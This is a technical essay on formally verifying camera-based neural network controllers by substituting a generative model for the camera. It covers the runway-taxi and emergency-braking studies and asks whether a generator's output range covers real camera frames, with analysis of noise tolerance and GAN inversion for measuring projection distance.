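# Measuring whether a generative model's output range covers real camera images

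## Proofs that replace the camera with a generative model

A vision-based controller is a neural network that turns a camera image into a control action, such as a steering angle or a braking force. In some designs the network only estimates where the vehicle is, and a fixed formula turns the estimate into the action. Both designs run in a loop. The action moves the vehicle, the camera records an image from the new position, and that image determines the next action. Engineers mostly check such systems by running them, on the road or in a simulator, and counting failures. Formal verification aims for a mathematical proof that no run from a given set of starting situations can end in a failure such as a collision.

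Tools for such proofs exist for controllers whose inputs are a few measured quantities, such as distance and speed. Proofs are much harder for controllers that use camera images. Each image contains thousands of numbers, which makes the computation heavy, and even before any computation, nobody can write down which images the proof should cover.

### Why the set of camera images has no definition

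*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2025) gives the example of requiring a network to correctly read every image of a car five metres ahead. Such an image depends not only on the distance but also on the look of the car, the weather and whatever else is on the road, and no formula lists the possibilities. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the gap as a missing function, because no equation takes a vehicle's state (the few physical quantities that describe it) and returns the pixels.

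Proving the requirement for all possible pixel values would mean covering about 10^308 images, even for a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels with 256 brightness levels. Nearly all of these are noise, and a controller that behaves well on all of them would have to ignore its camera. A more common choice is a small neighbourhood around one recorded image, in which each pixel may change slightly. Verifiers handle that well, but the result doesn't cover the different images the camera records as the vehicle moves. Geometric camera models, which compute the picture from the shapes in the scene, give an exact set of images, but Cai and colleagues consider them inapplicable to complex scenes.

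### What a verifier takes as input

A neural network verifier is a program that proves or refutes a statement about a network's outputs for a whole region of inputs at once. Each problem in the field's yearly competition gives the verifier a network file, a condition on the inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The simplest input condition is a box, which sets a lower and an upper bound for every input number. A verifier can report that the property holds, return a counterexample (a concrete input from the region that breaks the property), or run out of time. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing.

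The proofs rely on the output reachable set, which contains every output the network can produce from a given input region. For a network f and an input region η, *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines this set as {f(x) | x ∈ η}. If the set contains no forbidden outputs, the property holds. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) describes methods that compute the set exactly by passing the input region through the network layer by layer. This takes too much computation for large networks, so most tools instead compute a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain the true one.

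Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b and replaces negative results with zero. If a and b both lie between 0 and 1, its output lies between 0 and 2. A crude verifier passes only that interval to the next layer and drops the information about which a and b produce which output, so the bounds grow looser with every layer. The proofs remain valid, because the oversized set contains every actual output, and if it avoids the forbidden outputs, so does the network. However, the loose bounds leave many true statements unproved.

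### Joining the generator to the controller

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) works around the missing set of images by replacing the camera with a second neural network. Its test case is an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. The state consists of the crosstrack position p (the sideways distance from the centre line) and the heading error θ (the angle between the aircraft and that line). The controller estimates both from the image, and a fixed rule sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ, with position in metres and angles in degrees. An aircraft five metres off the line and parallel to it therefore steers 3.7 degrees back towards the line.

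A conditional generative adversarial network (conditional GAN) replaces the camera. A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers, called the latent vector, into an image. The discriminator receives both generated and training images and scores how likely each is to come from the training data. The discriminator learns to tell the two apart, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator cannot tell from training images. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive a label. Here the label is the state, so one can request an image from three metres left of the centre line at a heading error of two degrees. The latent vector represents whatever differs between two frames from the same state, such as how far along the runway the aircraft has rolled.

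Katz and colleagues used a latent vector of two numbers and trained on 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane. They made two simplifications to reduce the computation needed for the proof. First, they shrank the colour frames of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16, which cut each image from 216,000 numbers to 128 (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024, *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*). Second, they trained a smaller, simpler network to copy the original generator's images, and verified the copy. The original had 2.76 million parameters and the copy had 232,000 (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*).

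The generator's output has the same format as the controller's input, so the two form a single network that computes C(G(s, z)), where G is the generator, C is the controller, s is the state and z is the latent vector. In the taxi study, this network takes four inputs (p, θ and two latent numbers) and outputs estimates of p and θ. The image is only an internal layer of 128 numbers, which a verifier treats like any other layer. The four inputs are easy to bound. The state variables have natural limits, and Katz and colleagues confined each latent number to the interval from −0.8 to 0.8.

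Applying that interval to both latent numbers gives the latent box, the bounded set Z of latent vectors that the proof covers. The generator's range is the set of all images G(s, z) where s is an allowed state and z is in the latent box. It replaces the undefinable set of camera images and has a precise definition, even though nobody could list its members.

### From single steps to a reachable set

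Showing that the aircraft stays on the runway for a minute takes more than bounds on one output, so Katz and colleagues divided the state space, 22 metres wide and 60 degrees of heading, into a grid of 128 by 128, or 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For every cell, the verifier computes bounds on the steering angle over all states in the cell and all latent vectors in the latent box. The equations of motion turn these into bounds on the aircraft's next position and heading. This is easy for the taxiing aircraft because a larger steering angle always gives a larger change of heading, so the smallest and largest steering angles give the smallest and largest changes of heading. The bounds on position and heading form a rectangle of possible next states, and the method marks every cell that the rectangle touches.

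Repeating this from every marked cell gives a set of cells for each time step. Together, these sets contain the reachable set, which is every state the system can enter from the chosen start. The sets can grow quickly. When Cai and colleagues reran the method from a single cell, it marked 18 cells after one control step and 55 after two. Analysing both steps as a single large network reduced the 55 to 25. If the marked set stops changing, the aircraft can never leave it, and the proof then covers unlimited time.

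The same grid also allows a backward search for safe cells. The search starts with the cells beyond the runway's edge, which is 10 metres from the centre line. It repeatedly adds every cell from which the aircraft might move into one already included, and when there are no more to add, the remaining cells are safe.

Katz and colleagues proved two properties this way. First, the aircraft stays on the runway from a large set of starting states, including any position on the runway if the heading error is small enough. Second, from any start within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the centre line, the reachable set shrinks within roughly 20 seconds to a small region around the line. In the rerun by Cai and colleagues, that region had 661 cells, about 4% of the grid.

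A cell outside the proved set may still be safe. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues repeated the runway analysis for controllers that update at different rates, and could verify 90% of the state space at one update per second, 76% at ten and none at a hundred. Faster updates normally improve steering, but they also add steps to the analysis, and the looseness of the bounds accumulates with each step.

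### A second example: emergency braking

Cai and colleagues applied the approach to a car that must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. The task comes from Cai and Koutsoukos's earlier paper, *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), and runs in the driving simulator CARLA. The state is the distance to the obstacle, up to 60 metres, and the speed, up to 30 metres per second. One network estimates the distance from a frame of 32 by 32 pixels, and another sets the brake from that estimate and the true speed, 20 times per second. The generator receives the distance and four latent numbers, each between −0.01 and 0.01. Cai and colleagues proved 2,669 cells of a 10,000-cell grid safe, found crashes from 3,463 in simulations that included the generator, and left 3,868 undecided. Akinwande and colleagues have since decided every cell for the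 grey-image version, proving 6,536 safe and refuting 3,464, using 1,043 GPU-hours. Most of the refuted cells have little to do with vision, because by the braking constants that Akinwande and colleagues list, a car that brakes fully from the first instant still cannot stop in time in about 32% of the grid.

### What the proof covers

Written out, the taxi result is a statement about a sequence of states. Let D stand for the equations of motion. For every starting state s₀ in the proved set, and for every choice of latent vectors z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on from the latent box, the sequence

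s₍ₖ₊₁₎ = D(sₖ, C(G(sₖ, zₖ)))

never leaves the runway. The latent vector may jump from any value to any other between steps, so the proof takes in far more image sequences than a simulation campaign could sample. Within its terms the guarantee is very strong.

In the equation for a physical aircraft, a camera P and an environment e replace the generator and the latent vector: s₍ₖ₊₁₎ = D(sₖ, C(P(sₖ, eₖ))). The proof does not include the camera P, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world. In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues still had no formal guarantee relating their own generator to the camera it replaces.

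The proof would apply to the physical aircraft if, in every state the aircraft can reach and under every condition it can meet, the generator could produce the camera's image for that state from some latent vector in the box. Each real step would then be among the steps the proof has checked, and so would the whole run. The equations of motion must also be right (the taxi model assumes constant speed, for instance), but that is a separate, older problem. Without the condition on images, or some weaker version that tolerates small differences, the proof implies nothing about the physical aircraft.

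The condition could fail at several stages of the taxi study. X-Plane stands in for the camera, the first generator imitates X-Plane, the small network imitates the first generator, and the latent box keeps only part of what the small network can produce. Each stage can miss images that the previous one includes. Katz and colleagues measured how closely their generator reproduces the simulated frames, but that check is not part of the proof and does not measure how well X-Plane matches the real camera.

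### Missing images and surplus images

One way a generator can misrepresent a camera is by failing to produce images that the camera would record. For example, it might not produce images of a wet runway under a low sun if the training data contained no such frames. The proof then doesn't cover the missing images, so the theorem would still be true whatever the controller did on them.

The generator may produce images that no camera would record, such as a road with smeared markings or two centre lines. These images do not invalidate a safety proof, because a controller that is safe on a set of images is safe on every subset of it. They do make the proof harder to get, since the verifier has to bound the controller's response to them too, and a counterexample built on one of them may be a false alarm.

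Geng and colleagues compared a conditional GAN with a generator that has no latent vector, using the same verifier, on a CARLA braking task and three simple control games. The verifier's bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times wider with the GAN. They attribute this to the latent variables, whose limits have no physical meaning and so are too wide. Their ablation largely supports this explanation. On one task, balancing a pole on a cart, removing the latent vector and changing the training loss narrowed the bounds from 0.963 to 0.015, and adding a loss term that ties the images to the controller's actions made almost no further difference. But a generator without a latent vector produces only one image per state, while an outdoor camera can produce many different images of the same state.

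Changing the size of the latent box therefore reduces one error and increases the other. Katz and colleagues stopped at ±0.8 because latent values further out gave images with artefacts. This was a sensible way to remove surplus images, though it may also have removed some realistic ones. The braking benchmark uses a much smaller box. The 2024 preprint of the braking study lists the generator's four latent numbers as draws from a standard normal distribution, but the proof lets each vary only within ±0.01. A random draw lands in that box about four times in a billion. For any given distance, the proof therefore covers a very small part of what the generator can produce, whatever the generator may have learned about lighting or weather.

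Shrinking the box makes a proof easier, but the verifier's output doesn't show which images the smaller box leaves out. If the range includes images the camera would never produce, they turn up as failed proofs or as counterexamples that don't look like a real runway. Camera images missing from the range go undetected, because the verifier's computation uses no camera frames. Finding them requires recorded frames and a way to compare each frame with the range.

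## What it means for a generator to cover real images

A proof about generated images also applies to a physical vehicle if three premises hold. All three involve the same tolerance ε, a distance between images that may be zero.

1. Safety premise: from every starting state in the proved set, the vehicle avoids failure as long as each image the controller receives lies within ε of some image that the generator produces for the vehicle's current state.
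2. Coverage premise: every real frame, meaning every image from the physical camera, lies within ε of some image that the generator produces for the state in which the camera took the frame.
3. Dynamics premise: the equations of motion give the vehicle's actual next state.

If all three hold, the physical vehicle avoids failure too. The taxi proof established the safety premise for ε = 0, because the verifier checked only images that the generator produces exactly. A larger ε makes the coverage premise easier to satisfy but the safety premise harder, because the controller must be safe on more images.

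Akinwande and colleagues write that a guarantee of this kind holds for the real system to the extent that the model of the sensor and the scene is faithful. The coverage premise replaces "faithful" with a distance we can try to measure. Akinwande and colleagues also relax the dynamics premise by adding a bounded error to the motion at every step, which allows the equations to be slightly wrong. Methods in this field commonly depend on a known state and known dynamics. The method in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) does too, and it would need further guarantees before its results applied outside a simulator.

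The coverage premise compares each frame only with the images generated for the same state. Suppose the aircraft is three metres from the centre line, but glare on the runway makes the frame look like the generator's image for one metre. The frame is then close to an image in the generator's range, but that image is for the wrong state, and the controller steers back by about 0.7 degrees instead of 2.2. The verifier has checked that 0.7 degrees is safe from one metre away, but may not have checked that it is safe from three. Measuring coverage therefore requires knowing the vehicle's state for every frame.

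### Assumption 1 and Theorem 4.1

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, turned the coverage premise into a formal assumption and proved that the argument works. In the notation used so far, with P for the camera, e for the environment, G for the generator and Z for the latent box, their Assumption 1 is

sup over (s, e) of [ inf over z in Z of ‖P(s, e) − G(s, z)‖ ] ≤ ε.

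The inner part measures the distance from one frame to the nearest image that the generator can produce for the same state. The outer part takes the largest such distance over all states and environments, so even the worst frame must lie within ε. The latent vector may differ from frame to frame and need not be known. Ma and colleagues consider the assumption that the generator approximates the camera outright too strong, and offer this as a much weaker condition. In their view, whether it holds depends on having enough training data, a sufficiently expressive generator and enough latent numbers.

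The assumption covers "all environments", so someone has to decide which conditions count. If a lens covered in mud counts, the assumption can't hold with any useful tolerance. The latent box of an ordinary GAN doesn't help with this decision. Akinwande and colleagues instead use latent variables that represent physical quantities such as lighting, each with its own interval, so readers can at least see which conditions the box is supposed to include.

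To prove the theorem, fix a starting state s₀. Let Aₜ be the set of states in which the physical vehicle can be after t steps, under any sequence of environments. Let Bₜ be the corresponding set for generated images with the tolerance added. Both A₀ and B₀ contain only s₀. With D for the equations of motion and C for the controller, the later sets are

Aₜ₊₁ = all states D(s, C(P(s, e))), with s in Aₜ and e any environment;

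Bₜ₊₁ = all states D(s, C(x)), with s in Bₜ and x any image within ε of G(s, z) for some z in Z.

By Theorem 4.1, every state the vehicle can reach within K steps belongs to one of the sets B₀ to B_K. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe for K steps.

The proof is by induction. A₀ equals B₀. Now suppose that Aₜ lies inside Bₜ, and take any state s′ in Aₜ₊₁. The vehicle reached s′ from some state s in Aₜ after the camera recorded a frame x = P(s, e), so s′ = D(s, C(x)). Since s is also in Bₜ, and Assumption 1 gives a latent vector z in Z for which G(s, z) is within ε of x, the frame x is one of the images that the definition of Bₜ₊₁ allows at s. So s′ is in Bₜ₊₁. Therefore Aₜ₊₁ lies inside Bₜ₊₁, and the same step repeats up to K.

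The 2025 write-up of this proof has a small error, which Ma and colleagues corrected in the later conference version. It places the frame among the generated images instead of within ε of them. Both versions still have a technical gap, because an infimum of at most ε guarantees a generated image within ε only if some latent vector attains that infimum. A closed latent box and a continuous generator ensure this, but an unbounded latent space may require a slightly larger tolerance.

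The proof uses the assumption only at states in the sets Bₜ, so the generator may be poor at states that the vehicle cannot reach. But the latent vector must come from the same box that the verifier used. In the braking study, where each latent number stays within ±0.01, a perfect match at a latent value of 0.5 doesn't satisfy the assumption.

### Did anyone measure ε?

The theorem needs a value for ε, but Ma and colleagues neither give nor measure one in the 2025 version. They state the assumption, train a generator and report safety probabilities.

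In the version published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, Ma and colleagues added an empirical check. They trained generators with latent vectors of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 16, 32 and 64 numbers. For each image in a separate test set, they used a gradient search to look for the latent vector whose output had the smallest mean squared error, which is the squared brightness difference averaged over the pixels. The average error fell rapidly as the latent vectors got longer in all four of their settings, which were three simulators and a model car with a physical camera. The search can miss the best latent vector, so they rightly call the results pessimistic.

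However, an average cannot validate an assumption about the worst case. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and 999 of 1,000 test images match perfectly while one comes out white where it should be black. The average error is then only 0.001, but the largest is 1. No finite number of good matches can confirm the assumption, because a single frame with an error above ε would refute it. The check may also have been too generous. The main experiments draw each of ten latent numbers from between −1 and 1, but the description of the search doesn't mention keeping the latent vector within those limits.

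Neither version describes a run of the verifier, α,β-CROWN, that includes the tolerance. Including it would require replacing G(s, z) with G(s, z) + r, where r is an image with small bounded entries. For images of 8 by 16 pixels, this adds 128 inputs to the verification problem and loosens the bounds on the output. If Ma and colleagues left out the tolerance, their computed sets are those for ε = 0, and the theorem then requires the generator to reproduce every frame exactly. Their safety probabilities, which they derive from a sample of starting states using a second theorem, depend on the same assumption.

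### Four meanings of coverage

When people call a generator faithful or representative, they may have any of four conditions in mind.

Exact containment means that for every state s and environment e, some z in the latent box gives G(s, z) = P(s, e). This is Assumption 1 with ε = 0.

Containment within a tolerance is Assumption 1 with a positive ε. The word "coverage", used alone, refers to this condition.

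A generator contains a stated fraction, 1 − δ, of real images if a frame drawn at random from a named source has at least a 1 − δ probability of lying within ε of the generator's images for that frame's state. The claim has to name the source because containing 99.9% of frames from summer afternoons doesn't show that the generator contains frames from winter. The fraction also has to be high enough for the proof, because a run has many frames and the guarantee ends at the first one outside the tolerance. A high share of frames within tolerance therefore doesn't by itself mean that a high share of runs stay within it throughout.

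A generator matches the camera's probabilities when randomly drawn latent vectors produce images of each state as often as the camera would record them. GAN training aims for this match because a discriminator could exploit any type of image that appears too often or too rarely.

Exact containment implies containment within any tolerance, which implies containment of every fraction. A match of probabilities is less simply related to these three, because a generator's range can contain images that it almost never produces. Suppose that one latent number follows a standard normal distribution and controls the brightness of the scene. Below 4.5 the generator produces daylight, and from there it darkens the image until it reaches full night at 5. A random draw exceeds 4.5 about three times in a million, so a person who inspects 10,000 random samples will most likely see no dark image and conclude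 that the generator cannot produce night. Yet if the latent box extends to 5, the night images are in the range, and the verifier bounds the controller's response to all of them, regardless of how probable their latent vectors are. If the vehicle drives at night half of the time, the generator's probabilities are badly wrong, but containment may still hold.

The opposite failure is more dangerous for a proof. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is taken at night and the generator produces only daylight images. Its probabilities are then wrong by one part in 10,000, which a sample of ordinary size would hardly reveal, but its range contains no night images. If the generator matched the real distribution perfectly, almost every real frame would lie within any positive tolerance of an image it can produce. Even then, restricting the latent space to a box could remove the rare images.

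*Universality Theorems for Generative Models* (2019) uses a stricter mathematical condition, under which a generator succeeds if the Hausdorff distance between its range and the set of real images is below ε. This means that every real image lies within ε of some generated image, and every generated image lies within ε of some real one. Coverage requires only the first of these, since the second only rules out generated images that are far from every real image. The paper also proves that for any two data manifolds (smooth sets of points) of the same dimension, neural networks exist that map one almost onto the other. A suitable generator is therefore possible in principle if the latent space has as many dimensions as the images vary in, but this is not evidence that a particular trained generator is suitable.

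### Why exact containment fails

If a generator's range contained the real images exactly, a verifier could use ε = 0, as in the taxi study. But a generator with few inputs cannot exactly match images that contain sensor noise.

At a fixed state, the taxi generator has two free inputs, so its images form a surface of at most two dimensions in a 128-dimensional pixel space. This surface has zero volume, just as a curve on a page has zero area. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) proves a general form of this result. If each neuron multiplies its input by one constant when the input is positive and by another when it is negative, the whole network is linear for any fixed pattern of positive and negative inputs to its neurons. There are finitely many patterns, so the network's range lies in finitely many flat pieces, each with no more dimensions than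 the network's input.

A covering argument reaches the same conclusion without assuming a particular type of neuron, and *On Noise Injection in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) contains a version of it. The argument assumes only that, for some constant L, moving the latent vector by any distance moves the image by at most L times that distance. If we cut the square of latent vectors into N² small squares, the images from each small square fit inside a ball whose radius is proportional to L/N. In 128 dimensions, each ball has a volume proportional to (L/N)¹²⁸, so the N² balls have a total volume proportional to L¹²⁸/N¹²⁶. This total shrinks to zero as N grows, so the surface inside the balls has no volume.

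The surface's zero volume matters because sensor noise moves real frames off it. The noise changes every pixel independently, so repeated frames of one motionless scene scatter in all 128 directions. If the noise can take any value, a frame lands exactly on the surface with probability zero.

Digital pixels take only 256 values, but counting the possible noise patterns gives practically the same answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about five grey levels, the 128 pixels have roughly 10¹⁶⁹ noise patterns of similar likelihood. Two 32-bit latent numbers have at most about 2 × 10¹⁹ combinations, so the generator can match almost none of these patterns.

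The same example shows how large a tolerance must be. Suppose the generator reproduces the scene perfectly apart from the noise. Each pixel then contributes 0.02² = 0.0004 to the expected squared distance. Adjusting the two latent numbers can cancel the part of the noise that lies along the surface, which removes two of the 128 directions if the surface is nearly flat over such short distances. The expected squared distance is then 126 × 0.0004 = 0.0504, so the distance is about 0.02 × √126, or 0.22. Practically every frame lies between 0.18 and 0.27 from the nearest generated image. With a million pixels and the same noise, the distance is about 20.

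Any tolerance below 0.18 therefore fails for nearly every frame, even though this generator represents the scene perfectly. A tolerance large enough to cover the noise also allows images that noise would not produce. In the million-pixel case, a tolerance of 20 allows 400 pixels to change from black to white, because √400 = 20. Those pixels could form a 20-by-20 patch that hides a distant car. No controller can brake for a car missing from its input, so the safety premise may be false for every possible controller.

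These figures use the ordinary Euclidean distance. One could instead measure the largest difference at any single pixel. The largest of 128 noise values is typically about 0.06, and the largest of a million is about 0.10, so this tolerance hardly grows with resolution. It rules out the hidden car unless the car barely stands out from the road, and it gives the verifier a box as its input condition. But it also allows faint patterns across the whole image, which can cause neural networks to make errors. Ma and colleagues don't specify which distance Assumption 1 uses, although their 2025 notation, G(s, z) ± ε, suggests a band around each pixel.

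Shrinking the frame can remove much of the noise before the controller receives it. If each pixel of an 8-by-16 image averages about 560 camera pixels with independent noise of 0.02, the noise per pixel falls below 0.001 and the expected distance falls to about 0.01. Averaging doesn't remove differences that span many neighbouring pixels, such as a shadow or a wet patch, and these are more likely to change what the controller does.

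### Wong and Kolter's two properties

*Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) defines separate properties for containment and for probability, and measures both. Wong and Kolter wanted image classifiers that withstand realistic changes, such as fog or different lighting, for which no formula exists. Their generator g takes an image x and a latent vector z, and returns an altered version of x. The learned perturbation set of x is S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ρ}, where ρ is a chosen radius. The image x corresponds to the state in a vehicle proof, and the ball of latent vectors corresponds to the latent box. The training data are pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is a changed version of x.

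The necessary subset property holds for a pair (x, x̃) with approximation error at most δ if S(x) contains an image x′ with d(x′, x̃) < δ, where d is a distance measure such as mean squared error.

The sufficient likelihood property averages over latent vectors z drawn at random from the ball. Each z defines a probability distribution over images, centred on g(z, x), which assigns some density to the changed image x̃. The property holds at level δ if the average density is at least δ. For a night frame, the generator that rarely produces night images would have the necessary subset property with a small error, but the sufficient likelihood property only for a very small δ. Wong and Kolter recommend the necessary subset property for worst-case robustness and sufficient likelihood for producing extra training images.

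Their generator g is the decoder of a conditional variational autoencoder, which also has an encoder and a prior network. The encoder receives both images of a pair and returns a normal distribution over latent vectors. The prior network receives only x and returns another. The decoder reconstructs x̃ from x and a latent vector. Training reduces the reconstruction error and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two distributions differ.

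Wong and Kolter's Theorem 1 connects this training objective to the necessary subset property. Suppose that for a pair (x, x̃) the expected squared reconstruction error is at most M, and that the divergence in latent dimension i is at most Kᵢ, up to a constant factor. Choose a number α between 0 and 1, and let r be the radius that contains a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution. Then there is a latent vector z with

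‖g(z, x) − x̃‖² ≤ M/(1 − α) and ‖(z − μ)/σ‖ ≤ B·r + √(ΣKᵢ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation from the prior network, and B depends on the Kᵢ and approaches 1 as they approach zero. The theorem thus bounds both the approximation error and the latent radius needed to achieve it.

The error bound follows by contradiction. If every latent vector within radius r of the encoder's mean had an error above M/(1 − α), these vectors alone would raise the average error above M. So at least one of them has an error of at most M/(1 − α). The triangle inequality then limits that vector's distance from the prior network's mean, which is the centre of the perturbation set.

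The theorem applies to a pair for which M and the Kᵢ are small. It gives no reason to expect small values for a new pair, so it cannot show that the generator covers images outside the training data. Theorem 2 gives a similar bound for the average error over random latent vectors, but with an extra factor that depends exponentially on r and the Kᵢ.

Wong and Kolter measured the necessary subset property by running 50 steps of gradient search within the latent ball for each test pair. They used the average error over five random latent vectors as a substitute for sufficient likelihood. The table gives means over the test sets.

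| Images | Change | Error after search | Error of random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Noise of up to 0.3 per pixel | 0.25–0.27 | 0.32 |
| Handwritten digits | Rotation, scaling and shifting | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Small colour images | 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital damage | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Photographs, 125 × 187 pixels | Lighting | 0.006 | 0.049 |
| Photographs, 250 × 375 pixels | Lighting | 0.008 | 0.049 |
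| Photographs, 500 × 750 pixels | Lighting | 0.009 | 0.048 |

Wong and Kolter point out that comparing training and test values would show how well a perturbation set generalises, but their table includes only test values. They also do not report the largest errors after search, so the table cannot provide an ε for Assumption 1.

The digit results fit the argument about noise. For rotated and shifted digits, the search cut the error to a fifth of what random draws gave. For noisy digits it reduced the error little, even when the latent vector had 784 numbers, one for every pixel. The absolute errors for noisy digits are hard to interpret. No pixel changes by more than 0.3, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the unchanged digit would have a mean squared error of at most 0.09. Either the reported values use another scale, or the generator does worse than returning the original. Wong and Kolter left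 the three noise types out of the colour-image experiment because these types resemble unstructured noise, so the low error in that experiment is weak evidence about sensor noise.

The lighting photographs are real camera images of about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, with 30 scenes used only for testing. An error of 0.006 on scenes outside the generator's training data is encouraging, but the generator receives a photograph of the same scene as input and has to change only the lighting. A generator used in a proof about a vehicle has to generate the entire scene from a few numbers.

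Wong and Kolter set the latent radius just large enough to include the encoder's mean for every pair in a validation set, and argue that a set too large is generally better than one too small. The taxi and braking studies did the opposite and restricted the latent box. In the colour-image experiment, restricting the radius from 28 to 5 kept all the motion blur, defocus blur and compression damage, but left out fog, frost and snow.

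It is harder to prove results about large sets. Wong and Kolter certified classifiers with randomised smoothing, a statistical method that classifies many randomly altered copies of an image. Their most robust colour-image classifier was certified on 39.4% of test images at radius 3.9, which includes half of the encoded changes, and on none at radius 10.2, which includes three quarters. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023) later introduced a formal verification method that works on image sets of this kind without random sampling.

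The errors in the table also depend on the search. For the smallest photographs, the encoder's latent vector gave a mean error of 0.019, and gradient search reduced it to 0.006. For the largest, the error fell from 0.060 to 0.009. A large error may therefore mean that the generator cannot produce the image, or only that the search stopped at a poor latent vector.

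## Finding the generated image closest to a real frame

The projection distance of a frame x, recorded in state s, is its distance from the nearest image that the generator can produce for that state:

d(x, s) = min over z in Z of ‖x − G(s, z)‖.

Z is the latent box from the proof. A frame satisfies the coverage premise exactly when its projection distance, the distance to the closest image generated from a latent vector in Z, is at most ε. Checking the premise on recorded frames therefore requires solving one minimisation per frame. The search must keep the state fixed and vary only the latent vector, because the premise compares a frame only with images generated for the same state.

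Researchers call this kind of search GAN inversion, and most of them use it to edit photographs. For example, they find a latent vector that reproduces a portrait, shift it in a direction that makes the face look older, and generate the new picture. The same methods can measure projection distance, but some choices that are common in editing, where the goal is only to produce good pictures, distort the measurement.

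### Gradient descent and restarts

*Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network* (Creswell and Bharath, 2016) describes the basic procedure. It starts from a random latent vector, generates an image and computes the image's error against the target. The gradient of the error gives the direction to change each latent number to reduce the error. The procedure takes a small step in that direction, keeping the generator's weights fixed, and repeats until the error stops falling. If a step carries a latent number outside its allowed interval, the procedure can clip it to the nearest limit. The same clipping can keep a search inside a latent box.

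Gradient descent can stop at a latent vector that is far from the best one. Suppose changing one latent number slides a white centre-line dash along a dark runway. If the generated dash doesn't overlap the dash in the frame, a small shift leaves the pixel error unchanged. The gradient is then zero and the search stops, even though another latent value might match the frame perfectly. The usual remedy is to restart from many random latent vectors and keep the best result.

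Gradient descent gets less reliable as the latent vector gets longer. In *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019) tested it on networks with random weights, using outputs whose latent vectors they knew. It always recovered short latent vectors and always failed on those with 60 or more numbers. Their own method, which inverts the network layer by layer by solving linear programs, kept succeeding up to 109 numbers. For images of handwritten digits, they report that one descent takes several minutes on average, and it may need several restarts.

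### Encoders

An encoder is a network that maps an image to a latent vector in a single pass. It can be trained on the generator's own output by drawing latent vectors, generating an image from each, and training the encoder to recover the vectors from the images. Asperti and Tonelli (2022), in *Comparing the latent space of generative models*, trained an encoder this way for StyleGAN, a generator of face photographs. They note that overfitting is not a concern because the generator can produce unlimited new examples.

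However, an encoder trained only on generated images may do badly on real ones, even those the generator could match. Training it on real images brings back the risk of overfitting. The 2018 version of *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network* (Creswell and Bharath, 2018) advises against using encoders as a diagnostic tool because the encoder's mistakes would look like gaps in the generator.

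A hybrid method starts gradient descent from the encoder's output, which greatly reduced the errors in Wong and Kolter's lighting experiment. *GAN Inversion for Out-of-Range Images with Geometric Transformations* (Kang, Kim and Cho, 2021) runs 1,200 descent steps after the encoder, which takes about three minutes for a 1024 by 1024 pixel photograph. It also penalizes moving far from the encoder's output, because distant solutions are hard to edit. A search for the projection distance should leave out such penalties, since they can keep it from reaching the nearest image.

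### What a latent vector proves

Each of these methods returns a latent vector, and any latent vector z in the box proves an upper bound on the projection distance:

d(x, s) ≤ ‖x − G(s, z)‖.

Anyone can check the bound by running the generator once on z, however the search found it. If the bound is at most ε, the frame satisfies the coverage premise. If it is larger, the generator may be unable to produce an image within ε of the frame, or the search may have missed a better latent vector.

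A poor search can only overstate the distance, so its result is an upper bound. Upper bounds are enough for choosing ε, because the largest one over a set of frames is a tolerance that covers all of them (frames outside the set need a statistical argument). If that bound is loose, the verifier must prove safety for a larger tolerance than necessary, and the proof may fail. A large upper bound doesn't show that the generator misses some condition, such as a wet runway, because the search may have missed a closer image. Showing this requires a lower bound, which guarantees that no latent vector in the box produces an image closer than a certain distance.

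### Branch and bound

A neural network verifier can provide a lower bound on the Euclidean distance between a real frame and any image generated from a given region of latent vectors. For each pixel, it computes an interval guaranteed to contain the pixel's value in all of those images. If the frame's value lies outside the interval, the gap to the nearest end of the interval is the least by which any of those images can differ from the frame at that pixel. The square root of the sum of the squared gaps is the lower bound.

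For a large region, the intervals are wide and the lower bound on the distance to the real frame is often zero, so the method divides the region and bounds each part separately. It also generates an image from each part, and the distance to the closest image so far is an upper bound on the minimum distance. If the lower bound for a part exceeds this upper bound, the nearest image can't come from that part, so the method discards it. It keeps dividing the remaining parts until the upper and lower bounds nearly meet.

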